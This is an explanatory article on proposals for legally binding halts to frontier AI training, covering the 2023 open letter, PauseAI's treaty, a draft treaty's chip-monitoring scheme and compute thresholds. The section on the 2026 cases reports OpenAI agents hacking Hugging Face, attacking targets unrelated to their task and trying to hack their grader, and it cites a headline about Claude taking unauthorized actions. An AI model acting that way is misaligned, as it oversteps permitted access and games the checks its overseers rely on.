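# Hard pause: a binding, enforced halt on frontier AI training

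## What a hard pause is and where the idea came from

A hard pause is a legally binding halt, enforced by states, on training AI systems above a stated limit. The limit is meant to cover frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of general capability yet reached. A soft pause rests on a request, a promise or a company's own decision, and there is no legal penalty for breaking it. As of December 2026, no state has imposed a hard pause. There are bills, draft treaties and open letters, and much debate about whether any of them would help.

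"Hard pause" is an informal term with no agreed definition. Writers also call the same idea a moratorium, a halt, a ban or a compute cap. Anyone who proposes one has to decide what stops, whom the rule binds, what makes it binding, how states enforce it, and when it ends.

### Five things a proposal must settle

A hard pause stops training, but people could go on using existing models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, for example, would preserve access to current applications. It is harder to decide where to draw the line on training. *AI breakout time* sets out several options. A regulator could freeze every company at its current level, or let the laggards catch up with the leader and stop everyone there. It could name a dangerous capability and forbid anything beyond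 it. It could also cap the number of chips one company may hold, or the computation used in a single training run. A capability limit most directly addresses what people fear, but a developer usually has to train a model before anyone can test what it does. A cap on computation is cruder, but an inspector can apply it before the run starts.

A hard pause could be imposed by a national law, which binds the companies and people in one country, or by a treaty, which binds governments that then have to pass laws of their own. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers doing both in sequence, with the United States halting first and using the time its lead over China provides to negotiate an international halt. It also considers a simultaneous halt, and one in which the United States makes other countries halt before it does. How long the United States could pause alone depends on the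 size of its lead, which the paper leaves as an open question.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a September 2026 bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, is the most concrete recent proposal for a legally binding pause. It would outlaw superintelligence and, separately, pause "advanced AI development". A person who violated or tried to get around either rule could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors liken to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company would face what they call the "corporate death penalty". Their summary gives no numerical threshold for "advanced", so it is unclear exactly which development the pause would cover.

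Penalties work only if someone detects the forbidden training run. In *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggested a simple rule for a temporary, government-mandated pause, under which companies could have to use all their computing power for inference (running finished models) for outside customers. This would leave none for improving the next model, including models that a company keeps for its own use. The group regards this as a stopgap until there are rules that let training resume.

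The last element is the exit condition, meaning what must be true before the halt lifts. It can be a date, an institutional event, or a state of knowledge. Sanders and Casar chose an institutional event, and would end their pause once a new federal agency is running and has rules and a review process in place. Holden Karnofsky, in *We're not ready*, imagined an American moratorium that would last until there was a convincing, science-backed way of bounding the risks. Nobody knows whether a condition like Karnofsky's will ever be met, and a pause whose condition is too demanding to meet is in effect a ban.

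### What training is, and why the limit counts computation

Developers train a frontier model in two main stages. In pretraining, software runs the model over an enormous amount of text and adjusts its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, such as writing a program that passes a test, and the software strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward. Fortune (2026) describes this as learning by trial and error.

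Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in both stages, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A common rule of thumb is that pretraining takes six operations per parameter per token, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Pretraining a model with a trillion parameters on 1.7 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹², or roughly 10²⁵ FLOP.

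Lawmakers like the measure because a developer has to plan both numbers before it starts, so a regulator can demand them in advance. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, the amount of compute also corresponds to a model's performance, with occasional surprising leaps, so it roughly tracks what people care about. The European Union's AI Act already uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's SB 53 uses one of 10²⁶. Crossing these thresholds triggers duties such as disclosure and risk assessment. A hard pause would prohibit training above a threshold of this kind.

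*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends the use of compute as a proxy for risk but concedes that it is imperfect. Some models that take a great deal of compute pose little danger, and some that take little could pose a lot. The larger problem for a long pause is that methods improve, so the same capability takes less compute over time and a fixed cap allows increasingly capable models.

### The open letter of March 2023

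The idea reached a wide public through *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors. During it, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would check. Ordinary AI research could continue.

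The letter is mostly a request for companies to pause voluntarily, with a hard pause as the fallback. If the labs could not enact a pause quickly, governments "should step in and institute a moratorium". The institute separately urged governments to set up regulators and track large pools of computing power, but it did not specify the moratorium's legal form, penalties or end date.

It was also unclear what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. Nine days after the letter, the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) called training compute a good proxy and suggested that a pause could apply to runs above some threshold, but did not specify one.

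Its staff wrote the letter in consultation with AI experts, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in the field, who both signed it. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, a notice from the Quebec research center Bengio founded, dates the letter to 29 March. By the end of that month, the institute counted over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors among the signatories, and the total on its page later reached 31,810. A few of the early signatures were false, because the text had circulated before the institute was ready to publish it widely and people added others' names without their knowledge.

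The labs kept training larger models after the letter, and no government imposed a moratorium. Some critics had thought the letter's request too weak. *Mati's introduction to pausing giant AI experiments*, a post for newcomers, paired the letter with a reply in TIME by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, titled "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down". Yudkowsky wrote that states should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre to enforce a shutdown.

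Others thought the timing was wrong. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) judged that the 2023 proposal had made little sense at the time, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. In his view, the models of the day were too weak to show the behaviour that worried people, and studying them for it was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies that a pause would stop, so he has a stake in the question, but his objection to the letter is a real one. By September 2026, he thought the models had changed enough that extra time would be worth having.

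### The debate of September 2023

Six months after the letter, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism organised a written debate about pausing AI on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site with many readers who worry about AI risk. The participants all thought AI was dangerous, but they could not agree on what a pause was. In his summary of the debate, *Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander sorted the contributions into five positions.

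The simplest version was the letter's own, in which companies stop for six months. None of the participants would defend it, although many had signed the letter. They expected the labs to need more than six months to prepare for their next big run anyway, so the pause wouldn't delay the labs or achieve anything. Some also feared a sudden jump afterwards, once companies used the better hardware that had accumulated during the pause.

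A "surgical" pause would start just before AI becomes dangerous, when researchers have more advanced models to study. It would last about as long as the leading side's head start. If the West were two years ahead of China, for example, it would pause for slightly under two years. But nobody may know when AI is about to become dangerous or how long the lead is. David Manheim favoured a regulatory pause, which would last until governments had an agency able to examine new frontier models, somewhat as the Food and Drug Administration examines medicines. Rob Bensinger defended a total stop. The argument for it is that a sufficiently capable model might deceive the regulator or do harm while still being tested. Nora Belrose opposed any pause and expected one to backfire.

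Of these, the regulatory pause and the total stop are hard pauses, since both need governments to impose them. They differ mostly in what would end them. The surgical pause could be hard or soft. A single leading lab could carry it out alone, and Alexander notes that some labs had promised to do so when the time came.

The participants disagreed, but they shared a picture of what success would require. Governments would ban models that took more training compute than, say, GPT-4. They would also monitor high-performance chips at home and refuse to export them to countries that stayed out. This amounts to a hard pause, yet people who described it so similarly spent much of the debate misunderstanding each other. Manheim was most surprised by "how misleading the terms being used were", and concluded that many opponents were arguing against something the supporters had not proposed. *Deconfusing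 pauses*, another post on the Forum, makes the related complaint that the word "pause" covers both a long-term moratorium, which aims to prevent the most general AI and would need unprecedented international cooperation, and slowing down, which buys time and can use ordinary regulation.

### PauseAI's treaty and its numbers

PauseAI, a campaign group, put figures on the idea. In the version of its proposal dated 9 October 2024, PauseAI (2024) calls for a treaty among all members of the United Nations and an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The plan has two tiers. Above a modest size, for which the group gives a billion parameters as an example, a developer would need the agency's approval for each new training run. Above a much higher limit, nobody could train a general-purpose system at all without a guarantee of its safety. A model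 crosses that higher limit in any of three ways:

- it has more than 10¹² parameters;
- its training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP;
- its developers or others expect it to exceed GPT-4's capabilities.

PauseAI's proposal exempts narrow systems, such as software that reads scans for cancer. Inspectors would track chips, monitor energy use, visit data centres and semiconductor plants, and encourage whistleblowers. The halt would last until people know how to build the systems it covers safely and keep them under democratic control. PauseAI accepts that this may never happen, in which case it says nobody should ever train them. Individual countries could start at once, especially the United States, but the group does not expect any of them to keep pausing for long while others continue development. PauseAI explains how inspectors would find a forbidden training run but does not specify a penalty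 for the people who ordered it.

In a version dated 4 February 2025, PauseAI (2025) kept the two numerical limits but replaced the comparison to GPT-4 with a score of 86% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. The central demand has not changed since. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* describes it as a pause on advanced general-purpose AI, eventually secured by a binding international treaty.

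The industry passed these limits some time ago. GPT-4 had passed PauseAI's limit of 10²⁵ FLOP before PauseAI wrote it down. The research group Epoch AI lists the original GPT-4 among the models known to have taken more compute than that, so a rule meant to stop anything beyond GPT-4 would have stopped GPT-4 too. By Epoch AI's estimates, the first model over 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3 in February 2025, and Epoch AI projected from the trend that there would be around 30 such models by the start of 2027. The largest known run in its figures is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or fifty times PauseAI's limit.

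The fifty-fold figure may give the wrong impression of where the danger lies, however. On 5 December 2026, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed to Anthropic's disclosure that its frontier models had mostly used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including reinforcement learning, and often considerably less. A reply noted that this covers most of the Claude models released in 2026 and that the largest may have used more. Even so, several of the year's strong models used no more than ten times the compute PauseAI's limit would allow, yet are far more capable than GPT-4. Anyone drafting a hard pause now has to choose between a low limit, which would forbid a great deal, and a high one, which would leave some frontier models unrestricted.

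### How people use the phrase

Writers who say "hard pause" tend not to define it, and they don't always mean a legal one. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* contrasts "hard pauses" with a phased slowdown, in which labs lengthen the gap between major releases by, for example, two weeks at a time. "Hard" there means abrupt. The post counts the Future of Life Institute's letter among the "immediate hard stops", though the letter first asked companies for a voluntary halt and called for a government moratorium only if they could not enact one quickly. Similarly, "soft pause" doesn't always mean a voluntary one. In discussion around the 2023 debate, it meant a compute cap that rises every year, which a government could write into law.

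The legally binding version more often goes by other names. Karnofsky's term is "US-legislated moratorium". *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a 2023 draft, names the mechanism in its title, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* uses "Halt", capitalized. Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers*, calls for an "immediate, indefinite, and international moratorium".

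David Krueger, who teaches at the University of Montreal, also proposes a "hardwired" pause, a term easily confused with "hard pause." A hardwired pause is one way to enforce a hard pause. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which can only run approved models.

The companies prefer the milder word "pacing", according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), and Amodei says that pacing "does not mean halting model training". "Pause" on its own can still refer to a purely private decision. Irving's *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) defends a pause in which a single lab stops its own capability research, on terms that it sets for itself and that no law enforces.

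## How a hard pause differs from voluntary, conditional and partial pauses

A pause can be both hard and conditional, although people sometimes treat the two as rival proposals. "Hard" and "soft" describe what happens to a developer that doesn't stop, while "conditional" describes what starts the halt. For example, a fire code that requires everyone to leave a building when the alarm sounds is compulsory, and it is also conditional because nobody has to leave before then.

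A pause on AI training can be voluntary or binding, and either kind can be immediate or conditional. A company can choose to stop today, or promise to stop if one of its models fails a safety test. A government can order every company to stop today, or pass a law requiring them to stop if a model fails a test. Both government options are hard pauses, and the second is also conditional.

### One trigger, four kinds of enforcement

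*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) sets out a scheme that could be soft or hard. Developers or outside auditors test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security holes in software or helping to design a biological weapon. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and working on similar models. The developer also stops deploying such models, restricts access to any it has already released and holds back related research. Other developers hear about the failure and stop work on similar models too. The developer then contains the model, works out why it failed and tries to make it safer. Work resumes once certain safety thresholds are met.

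Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which have the same trigger and differ only in enforcement. Under voluntary pausing, a developer that doesn't pause faces public pressure and perhaps a whistleblower. Under a pausing agreement, developers sign a contract with one another, and any that breaks it pays a penalty. With a mutual auditor, developers all let one outside organisation test their models and tell them when to stop and when they may resume. Under required pausing, the law requires developers to stop, and a regulator can investigate them, fine them and decide when they restart.

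Only required pausing is a hard pause. The two contractual versions are harder to classify. A contract is legally binding and breaking it costs money, but the state doesn't impose the halt or police it. Alaga and Schuett note that in many legal systems it is difficult to force a party to do what it promised, so a developer that valued its next model more than the penalty could pay and keep training.

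Even required pausing may bind only the developer whose model failed. In Alaga and Schuett's description, the law compels that developer to stop, and the regulator then alerts the other developers, "asking them to also suspend similar activities". If that is only a request, competitors can legally continue. Alaga and Schuett also leave open how similar a model must be before its developer has to stop, which would matter a great deal to a company partway through a training run.

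A conditional pause is easier to agree to because it waits for a trigger. In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% thought companies should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Defining "sufficiently dangerous" is much harder. Alaga and Schuett want the threshold to be high, because pausing is so disruptive, but low enough to catch dangerous models, and they don't propose a number. They also warn that a developer running its own tests can, deliberately or not, run them in a way that keeps its models below the threshold. A ban on training above a compute threshold avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on those tests.

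### Karnofsky's "partial pause"

Holden Karnofsky would have liked a pause that didn't depend on a failed test. In *We're not ready*, he wrote that if everyone shared his view of the risks, there would be a global halt, backed by regulation, on general improvements to AI beyond the current state of the art. The halt would also cover new hardware for large training runs and the algorithmic advances that feed into such improvements. Developers could take a further step once it clearly carried negligible catastrophic risk, and would then stop again. He thought this could plausibly go on for decades.

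He didn't expect the world to agree to a full pause, and he worried that campaigning for one would produce a "partial pause" instead. Some countries might stop while researchers moved to others. Governments might ban large training runs but still allow better algorithms, more chips and improvements to finished models. The rules might have so many loopholes that only the conscientious obeyed them, or they might restrict releasing models but not training them.

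A pause is partial if it leaves some AI development unrestricted, and a partial pause can still be hard. A law that punished large training runs with prison but did not restrict improvements to existing models would be a hard pause on large runs and a partial pause on AI progress.

Karnofsky didn't oppose every partial pause. He would probably have welcomed an American law against training runs above the current frontier, even one that was weakly enforced at first and ignored hardware and algorithms, because it would show other countries that the United States took the danger seriously. He would have opposed a similar halt under a patchily enforced executive order that the next president was likely to overturn. Both halts would be legally binding and have the same gaps in coverage, so they would differ mainly in how likely they were to last. He held both opinions with little confidence.

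In the meantime he backed responsible scaling policies, in which a company says in advance which capabilities would make it stop unless certain protections were in place. He saw a political advantage in them, because people who disagree about whether or when AI will be dangerous can still agree on what they would do if it were. Someone who thinks the danger is remote gives up little by promising to stop when it arrives. Karnofsky regarded these policies as a first draft for regulation, which he thought would be necessary and should be stricter than anything the companies imposed on themselves.

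Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. One commenter wondered how far this explained his preference. Others argued over whether Anthropic's policy specified when the company would pause. A defender pointed to its definition of a dangerous capability level, and another reader replied that the policy still didn't specify how long a pause would last or what would end it. That is a fair complaint about many conditional pauses, which tend to define the trigger more carefully than the exit condition.

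### What the 2023 labels describe

The labels in *Pause For Thought* are confusing partly because each describes a different feature of a halt: its length ("simple"), its start ("surgical"), its end ("regulatory") or its scope ("total stop").

A regulatory pause can become a total stop without anyone deciding to stop training. Alexander compares this to housing in San Francisco, where, he says, officials almost never approve new homes. If a developer needs a licence for each frontier model and the agency never grants one, training has stopped, whatever the law is called. Matthew Barnett, another participant in the debate, made the related point that some moratoria, such as the ban on above-ground nuclear tests, began as temporary measures and became permanent.

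A hard pause can serve either as a long moratorium or as a way of slowing down, and its exit condition usually shows which is intended. A moratorium has to keep up with new methods, since one gap could eventually defeat it. Slowing can be piecemeal, and even one country's compute limit helps a bit. A state can also slow AI by law without stopping any training, for instance by making companies wait before they use a new model, but that would not be a hard pause.

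### The cases of 2026

None of the halts and delays that companies announced in the second half of 2026 is a hard pause, though reporters called some of them pauses. The table compares them with the year's main government action and two legislative proposals.

| Case | Binding? | Enforced? | Covers training? | Covers all developers? | What ends it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's halt, August | No | No | Some reinforcement learning | No | Two weeks; for the largest run, safety validation |
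| Anthropic's delay, November to January | No | No | Pretraining of its next model | No | Anthropic's own judgement |
| Anthropic's waiting rule | No | No | No, only the use of a new model in research | No | 14 days after each model's training |
| "Pacing the Frontier" statement, July | No | No | No, it requests tools for slowing down | No, though the tools would be for the whole frontier | Nothing to end |
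| Commerce Department order, June | Yes | Yes | No, only access to finished models | No | Officials restored access |
| Amodei's proposed blocking power | If enacted | If enacted | Yes, past certain capability thresholds | Within one country | Matching improvements in safety |
| Sanders–Casar bill | If enacted | If enacted | Yes, but "advanced" has no number | Within one country | A new agency with working rules |

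OpenAI stopped because its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test in July. Amodei describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that the break-in surprised OpenAI's officials. Tests had also indicated that an upcoming model, Astra, might have "critical" hacking abilities.

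OpenAI first suspended research-computer jobs in which frontier models might run code, according to Yicai's Chinese news report *OpenAI：暂时放缓扩展速度* (2026). On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest deployment models for two weeks. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run would stay on hold until safety validation was complete. Smaller runs continued, as Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* shows, so the pause covered only some training, as reported in ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). This was close to a conditional pause, because an incident triggered it and the largest run could resume only after passing a test. But OpenAI decided what counted as passing, and could have restarted at any time without breaking a law.

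Anthropic's delay had no such trigger. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights (its learned parameters) from theft and to improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as people intend). He said no incident had prompted the decision. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that it has also held back the general release of new frontier models until its software for catching misuse improves.

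Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares closed almost 16% higher that day, though they had been trading for less than two weeks and could have risen for other reasons. A six-week delay is weak evidence of whether the company would stop if that meant losing its lead. Only a rule that also binds its rivals would remove that problem.

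Anthropic's other commitment is that, for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research aimed at making future models more capable. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated the effect of both measures for the AI Futures Project. The pretraining delay would set back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, since research continues in the meantime. If Anthropic kept to the waiting rule as AI took over more of the research, the rule would set back the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The model has very wide uncertainty, but its medians suggest that a rule that stops no training can slow progress more than a halt to pretraining.

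For people who want a real stop, both measures are tiny. Häggström had earlier compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and took Amodei to be offering to slow down to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), after reading the details, he revised the figure to 85. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks instead whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all, especially when the person proposing the rules runs the company that is winning. This objection would also apply to a much longer delay.

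Amodei's September plan gives governments a role. First, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with roughly an employee's access, to check that it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this step unilaterally. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

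In November, Amodei (2026) made the plan more specific in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlined a law requiring risk assessments, independent testing and evaluators inside every frontier company. The law would also impose a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successors, compared with the 14 days Anthropic is trying out. The government could block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

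Amodei rejects pausing AI in the same essay, but this last power is in effect a conditional hard pause, because the state would stop a training run, by law, when a stated trigger occurred. The two views are consistent because he rejects stopping AI development as a whole, and the blocking power would apply only to models whose safeguards had not kept pace with them. It resembles Alaga and Schuett's required pausing, except that competitors would not stop too. Lifland supports giving the government this power but expects bitter arguments over each decision, since the science of assessing these risks is so immature. He would rather cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research.

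The "Pacing the Frontier" statement of July 2026, from staff at AI companies, was more cautious. Its signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They left open whether anyone should use these tools to slow down, so a person could sign while opposing every pause proposed so far.

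The one case with real legal force applied to finished models, not to training. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended both for several weeks before access returned (Fortune, 2026), and officials then made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because it had similar capabilities. Alaga and Schuett had suggested in 2023 that a regulator might enforce a pause with powers it already had, and the order shows that the US government can do something of the kind quickly. But Anthropic could go on training better models. For anyone concerned with what companies build rather than who may use it, this is the mis-aimed restriction that Karnofsky had worried about.

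Two further proposals ask for an actual halt. In September 2026, more than 60 organisations and experts called for a global moratorium, which would cover developers beyond the reach of American law, but their call binds nobody until governments act on it. The Sanders–Casar bill of the same month comes closest to the definition of a hard pause, because it would impose a halt by statute. But Congress has not passed it, and developers outside American jurisdiction could carry on training if it did.

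## Whether a hard pause could be enforced

The most detailed plan for enforcing a hard pause is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher and three colleagues published in November 2025. They believed it would be technically sufficient to hold off superintelligence if governments adopted it at once, but wrote that the political will to do so did not exist.

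### The draft treaty

The United States and China would lead the coalition and form its Executive Council. Each could veto the decisions of a technical body that would run the agreement from day to day. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to open its code and data to the technical body and wait for written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs would need no permission. Further training of existing models would have a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP, since the weights of many are public and nobody can recall them. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

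These limits are low. The European Union's threshold is ten times the level at which the treaty bans training, and California's is a hundred times that level. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. The treaty sets its limits low to leave a margin, because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous and because methods keep improving. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, including three others that would ban training above a higher limit, one at 10²⁵ FLOP and two at 10²⁷.

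Inspectors can enforce a limit on computation only if they know where the chips are. The treaty counts chips in H100-equivalents, after a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models. The technical body would also track each new chip from the factory to a declared site, and production would stop at any factory it could not monitor. Monitoring new chips is probably the most practical part of the plan, because so few companies can make the parts. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all of those chips, and three companies make the memory.

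Inspectors would install tamper-proof cameras in the declared facilities, measure power and network traffic, and rerun declared jobs to check that the owners had described them honestly. If inspectors still couldn't tell what some chips were doing, those chips would stay off. Chips that securely reported their own use would make much of this unnecessary, but the paper estimates that they will take two to five years to develop.

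Inspectors would start with the largest sites, monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents from the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They would reach the smallest covered clusters by the second year. The treaty itself gives countries 120 days to find and declare all covered clusters, so under the proposed schedule many small ones would miss the deadline by more than a year.

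A country that suspected a secret site could request a challenge inspection. The host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours and accept up to 20 such visits a year. But the Executive Council must approve each visit by consensus, and its only initial members are the United States and China. As drafted, either could block an inspection on its own territory, and the other would have to rely on its intelligence services.

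Each country would set its own penalties for people who carry out forbidden research. A country that broke the agreement could face extra monitoring, sanctions or a demand to surrender hardware. As a last resort, other members could sabotage its AI projects or attack its data centres, and they could do the same to a country that had never joined. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up its larger chip clusters and its chip-making equipment. The paper admits that this may not work. North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, and sanctions did not stop its weapons programme.

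The paper also proposes a gradual route to the treaty. The United States and China would begin by making a joint declaration and sharing some information, then notify each other of large training runs, then test inspection methods, and only then adopt the ban. Arms control has often developed this way. The paper warns, though, that verification gets harder as chips spread, which is a drawback of starting gradually.

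### How many chips a forbidden run needs

The number of chips a run needs follows from a simple formula:

chip-days = FLOP ÷ (operations per second × utilisation × 86,400)

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the standard precision. At 40% utilisation, it performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ a day, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 29,000 chip-days, or some 290 chips for 100 days. The treaty's estimate is lower, at about 11,700 chip-days, because it assumes faster, less precise arithmetic. The table uses the slower rate.

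| Threshold | What it triggers | Chip-days | Chips for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP (draft treaty) | Approval and monitoring | 290 | 3 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP (draft treaty) | Ban | 29,000 | 290 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP (European Union) | Legal duties | 290,000 | 2,900 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP (California) | Legal duties | 2.9 million | 29,000 |

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can find most sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them. Such a site draws about 10 megawatts, and its cooling equipment looks out of place on a building of that size. In one test they cite, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed the only four smaller ones in the sample. A site with 290 chips would draw about a third of a megawatt and look like an ordinary commercial building.

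Of the runs in the table, only the one at California's threshold needs a site that satellites would reliably find. A ban at that level would be much easier to police, but it would have allowed near-frontier models of 2025 such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the treaty proposal's figures. A ban at 10²⁴ FLOP would have stopped that model, but other countries could not check compliance from outside and would need inspectors, sales records and people willing to talk.

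Sales records help a good deal. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the rest is traceable too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. A training run at the treaty's limit would need fewer than one in 3,000 of those chips. They conclude that as the permitted scale falls, inspectors will lose the ability to find hidden chips well before the ability to monitor known chips or track new ones. But the 10,000-chip figure comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better.

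With present methods, a hidden training run on 290 chips would produce a model well behind the best that companies already have, so it wouldn't necessarily be a disaster. It would become dangerous if methods improved enough for a small run to do what now takes a large one.

### Why a fixed threshold weakens

The draft treaty relies on a 2024 estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP next year would produce a model that takes 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP today. To hold capability steady, regulators would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year. After a little over four years, the limit would be 10²² FLOP, which three chips can reach in 100 days. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed to about a seventh.

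The threefold figure may now be too low. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. This faster progress doesn't convert directly into a yearly saving in compute, because larger training runs also improve models.

Better methods can let developers train more capable models within a compute limit, so the treaty would restrict research as well as training. It would cover work that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training across many scattered sites, and the design of better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue.

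Checking what people are researching is much harder than counting chips. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents to work out about half of the innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. No known method could find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret laboratory would probably need more chips eventually. It would also need skilled people, and Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people matter for frontier research.

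Scher lists 28 ways to check for forbidden research. Whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work look most useful against secret projects. Governments could offer asylum to informants and their families, and could pay for information, as the US securities regulator does; it has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. In companies that inspectors already know about, software could scan research code and alert a person only when it found something suspicious. Inspectors could also examine the code for large training runs. An unpublished method would suggest forbidden research, and the check would keep a secret laboratory from using its discoveries on the biggest clusters. Scher guesses that making the research a crime would cut the effort devoted to it to 1–10% of its former level, but calls the figure speculative.

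Much of this enforcement depends on secret projects needing human researchers, who might expose the work or be deterred by the threat of prison. When the treaty was drafted, existing models did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence, so the plan could concentrate on preventing new training. According to Amodei, models now do much more of the work of building their successors. Scher notes that once models can do the research themselves, a secret project needs only computing power, and that small models can run on consumer hardware. This is a serious problem for the treaty as drafted, because inspectors would have to monitor what finished models were working on, which the proposal predicted would be harder than spotting a new training run.

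### How long an agreement could last

Even with good inspectors, a pause may become harder to maintain the longer it lasts. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a pause between two rival countries, each of which would gain by cheating if it got away with it.

One country leads and the other is six months behind. If only the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because 81% of its initial progress comes from what it learns from the leader, and there is less to learn as the gap closes. If both stop under an agreement, the gap stays the same. But each country's computing power keeps doubling every six months, so the later the follower starts cheating, the faster it can catch up. It would need 8.6 months after a year of the pause and 5.7 months after two years, which would give the leader less time to respond.

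Gan then assigns a value to each outcome. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2, and the one that kept pausing gets 0.6. If the other side discovers the cheating in time, it restarts its own programme and both get 1.0.

Let *m* be the average number of findings per month that monitoring would produce against a cheat, and *w* the number of months in which a finding would still be useful. The chance of catching the cheat in time is 1 − e^(−*mw*). Complying is at least as good as cheating if

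2.5 ≥ 3.2e^(−*mw*) + 1.0(1 − e^(−*mw*)),

which requires *mw* to be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383. Monitoring costs each country 27*m*. Neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from a joint pause compared with a race, so *m* can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.0556. Both conditions can hold only if *w* is at least 0.383/0.0556, or about 6.9 months.

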